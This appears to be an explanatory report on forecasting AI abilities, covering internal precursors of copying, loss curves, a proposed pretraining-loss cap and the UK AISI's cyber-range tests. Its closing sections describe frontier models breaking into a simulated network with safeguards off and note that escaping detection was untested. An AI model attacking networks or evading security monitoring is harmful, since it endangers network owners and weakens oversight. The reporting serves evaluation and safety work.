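Researchers can also look inside the network during training for precursors, which are measurable changes that come before an ability shows in the model's answers. The best-studied example is copying. Baherwani and colleagues saw one attention head come to focus on the preceding token and another on the token to copy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models in an early study of this mechanism began to copy after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training and had gained nothing from repeated text before that. If the head that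 focuses on the preceding token forms first, its appearance could be an early sign of copying.

Howe (2026) tested this idea in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with 30 two-layer transformers that were trained on an artificial language and differed only in their seeds. The rule raised an alarm as soon as a head in the first layer gave enough weight to the preceding token. The models acquired the copying ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15 percent of the time until the ability appeared still to go. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the change was already under way.

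Howe then predicted in advance that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs in a new artificial language.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn to copy. Some saw text without repetition, and others had only one layer, which is too few for the copying mechanism. The rule gave no false alarms for these models, but in this simple language, a model had little reason to attend to the preceding token except for copying. Howe therefore designed a second kind of language in which the preceding token was useful in itself, and again prevented the models from learning to copy. This time the rule gave false alarms in 10 of 10 runs. Howe then added a second condition, that the model's predictions also had to be slightly better on repeated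 text at the same time. The combined rule gave no false alarms in either kind of language, and in the harder one it preceded copying by a median of 1,900 steps.

The delay between the alarm and the ability also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) or the amount of text per step more than doubled it. The delay was more consistent as a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84 percent of the way to the ability. A forecast range based on this proportion included the actual result in all five runs at a new learning rate.

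This is one author's study of one ability in small models. In *The Kinetics of Training*, also a single-author study, Dong (2026) applied the same precursor to public models with up to about a billion parameters. Dong calibrated the rule on five models from the Pythia family and then used it to estimate when copying appeared in six others, with a median error of 5 percent. This is only modest evidence for the rule, because the six models were closely related to the first five. Howe found that five Pythia models all began to copy at about the same point in training, so guessing that point for a new one would probably have come close too.

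The result is compatible with the finding of Baherwani and colleagues that abilities arrive at random times, though Dong presents it as a counterexample. The seed may make the timing impossible to know before a run begins, but the precursor may still reveal it during the run.

### How the methods compare

All of these methods require someone to name the ability first. They differ in what else they need and in whether they work while models still fail at the task.

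| Method | What it needs | Works while scores are at chance? | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting pass rates (OpenAI) | Problems that small models sometimes solve | No, some attempts must succeed | 1,000 times the compute |
| Fitting accuracy (Krajewski and colleagues) | Scores at least 5 points above chance | No | 6.7 times the compute |
| Attainable scores (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores of many earlier models | No | Later models, within the same range of compute |
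| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples of the task | Yes | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Written solutions and some early scores | Not shown | 18 times the compute, within one run |
| Precursors (Howe) | A known internal mechanism | Yes | 975 steps in the main experiment, 1,900 with the combined rule |

The GPT-4 forecast had a thousandfold lead, but on problems that much smaller models could already sometimes solve. For abilities that had not yet appeared, the best lead so far is about fourfold, and Snell and colleagues think high-stakes decisions may need a lead closer to a thousandfold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers cannot yet tell whether new prediction methods will make emergent abilities easier to forecast.

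Researchers could in principle use precursors to forecast an ability that no model has ever shown, but only if they already know which mechanism to watch. Howe points out that they don't know this for most abilities of concern. The developer of a very large model would also have trouble measuring the false alarm rate, because that takes several training runs in which the ability cannot develop, and the developer usually has only one run.

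## What can developers foresee about their next frontier model?

Most of the methods above come from studies of small or openly available models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss measurements for their leading models, which give outsiders a partial view of what the developers can foresee.

### Abilities on OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the single process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, progress in that process should show where AI is heading. The table gives the main points on Pachocki's scale. Its middle column converts each log-perplexity, or loss, into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct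 token (e^(−loss), a geometric average).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 0.47 | Breakthroughs in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.51 | Further transformative abilities (expected) |

Pachocki matched the mathematical breakthroughs to a loss of 0.76 after they had happened. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

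The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 does come in advance, but it is vague. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself. This forecast is about a particular field, but it doesn't specify what a model would have to do for it to count as correct. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was for a specific score on a specific test, and even the loss thresholds of Du and colleagues applied to four particular exams. A developer who expects the next base model to reach 0.70 can infer that it will be stronger and guess from experience that a gain of this size will bring something important.

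*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several limits of the measure that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies cannot easily compare their losses, the measure is only distantly related to evaluations that anyone could act on, and it ignores progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows how far the loss can fall, either.

### A break in the trend

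The curve also shows how hard it is to predict when models will reach a given loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's data on 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Each model's loss was measured on the same text, which OpenAI had taken from its own codebase and held out from training. The researchers fitted two straight lines to loss against release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a fourfold to tenfold increase in speed, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about METR's work.

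Someone who had extended the older line by nine months would have expected a drop of less than 0.02, but the newer line drops by about 0.12 in that time. The next step, from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68, would take about five or six months at the newer line's rate and roughly three years at the older line's.

Whether the recent rate will last depends on its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then finished a model called Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply its unused computing power in several quick steps. gw does not claim to know this is true, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, the fast decline should slow once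 OpenAI has caught up.

The earlier part of OpenAI's curve fits the idea that the company was catching up. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, provides a partial check. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. They think this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If OpenAI was catching up, we would expect a smaller change at Anthropic, which had not stalled. But catching up cannot explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster, if it did. The two companies used different text, so their losses are not directly comparable.

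A trend over time can also break while the scaling law holds. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, data and model size, but OpenAI's graph has only dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same graph with training compute on that axis. If OpenAI used far more compute from early 2026, a scaling law fitted to its own small models might have predicted the lower losses quite well. People outside the company, who had only the dates, would still have been surprised.

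Some of the pattern might come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If the number of tokens fell by 10 percent, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have a loss of 1.01 per token instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it came too early to explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text.

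### Progress that the loss misses

Pretraining loss describes only the base model. Post-training now includes a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters change to make successful attempts more likely. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

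The arrival of such reasoning models changed the overall trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, including the index, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. However, a change would have been hard to detect, because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

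The loss and the capability measures have therefore started improving faster at different times. Epoch's index began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss barely changed. OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching speedup.

Three METR researchers proposed a possible explanation for the mismatch in a note of 5 December 2026, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can gain on benchmarks even if its base model hardly improves, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. According to the note, the balance between the two factors has varied among OpenAI's models. If the company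 improved its models' reasoning in some years and its base models in others, the index could rise steadily throughout.

An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that that year's acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, someone forecasting Anthropic's models could have learned more from what had happened at OpenAI than from Anthropic's own past scores.

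Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities with almost no change in loss, so loss misses much of what makes models capable. Lorica reports two further concerns, that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

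### How much models gain at the same loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, put a number on the progress that loss leaves out. The study, published on 30 November 2026, used 19 reasoning models whose developers have released the parameters, so that anyone can measure the loss of the base model. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the losses so that differences between tokenizers would not matter, and then fitted

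index score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c is the yearly rise in score among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about half as fast as progress overall. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress, assuming the result carries over to the leading closed models.

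The formula accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores, which suggests that loss and release date together are closely related to overall strength. But Ivanov fitted it to existing models and did not use it to predict later ones. The release date also stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, from better reinforcement learning to longer chains of reasoning, and a forecaster cannot tell from the date which of these changes will continue. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate does not include the jump that came with the switch to reasoning. Another change of that kind could again make a model much stronger than its loss suggests. Ivanov also warns that the rate might differ if companies had to rely on post-training alone.

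Another objection to Pachocki's curve is that OpenAI measured loss on code. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their losses might have improved more on code than on language in general. Ivanov calculated perplexity on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all written after the models' training data ended. The results for the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the estimate. This is some evidence that code can stand in for other text. But the study included none of the closed models on OpenAI's curve, so it doesn't show that their loss fell as steeply on other text as on code.

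The link between loss and ability could also weaken if companies had a reason to keep their reported loss high. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, one of the most consequential abilities could arrive without any further drop in loss.

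### Testing the finished model

Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly. Such tests come too late to predict the results of training, but they can still inform decisions about release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models' attempts at the hardest one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

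| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Some conditions made the test easier for the models. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, and the range was smaller than most company networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. But this made the test a better measure of ability, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it.

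GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as with GPT-3's arithmetic, they may reflect how the model was tested. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A time limit alone can make a large difference. The median time for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes was 42.6 hours, so if AISI had stopped every run after one day, at least six of them would have counted as failures. AISI therefore treats even the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

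Luck also matters, because a model that succeeds in one run out of twenty has a better than even chance of failing twelve runs in a row. The forecast for GPT-4 depended on sampling many attempts to measure low pass rates, which is harder when a single attempt can take days.

The success counts cannot show whether partial progress signaled the change from no successes to success in every completed run, because they work like an exact-match score on a very long answer. A modest gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have been fairly close to success or still a long way off. A record of how far each attempt got would help distinguish these cases, much as counting wrong tokens did for arithmetic. It would be less informative if the model got stuck at a single step that required something new.

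AISI expected models to improve, since it spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, but it misjudged how soon they would succeed. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", and Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. The large drop in OpenAI's loss curve between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 was a general warning, but no one had a formula for converting it into a chance of success on this network.

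Both Astra models also carried out original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had planted a weakness in earlier ranges for the models to find, but it did not plant one in this range, so the models had to discover a way in themselves. A tester who had kept using the older ranges could have recorded repeated successes without learning that the models could do this.

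Every test leaves some abilities unmeasured. AISI's simulation had no security team, for instance, so AISI could not learn whether the models would have escaped detection. Testers also need new tests as models master the old ones. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. AISI plans to run the next version of its range from two starting points, one outside the network and one already inside it, to measure a model's ability to break in separately from what it can do afterward.
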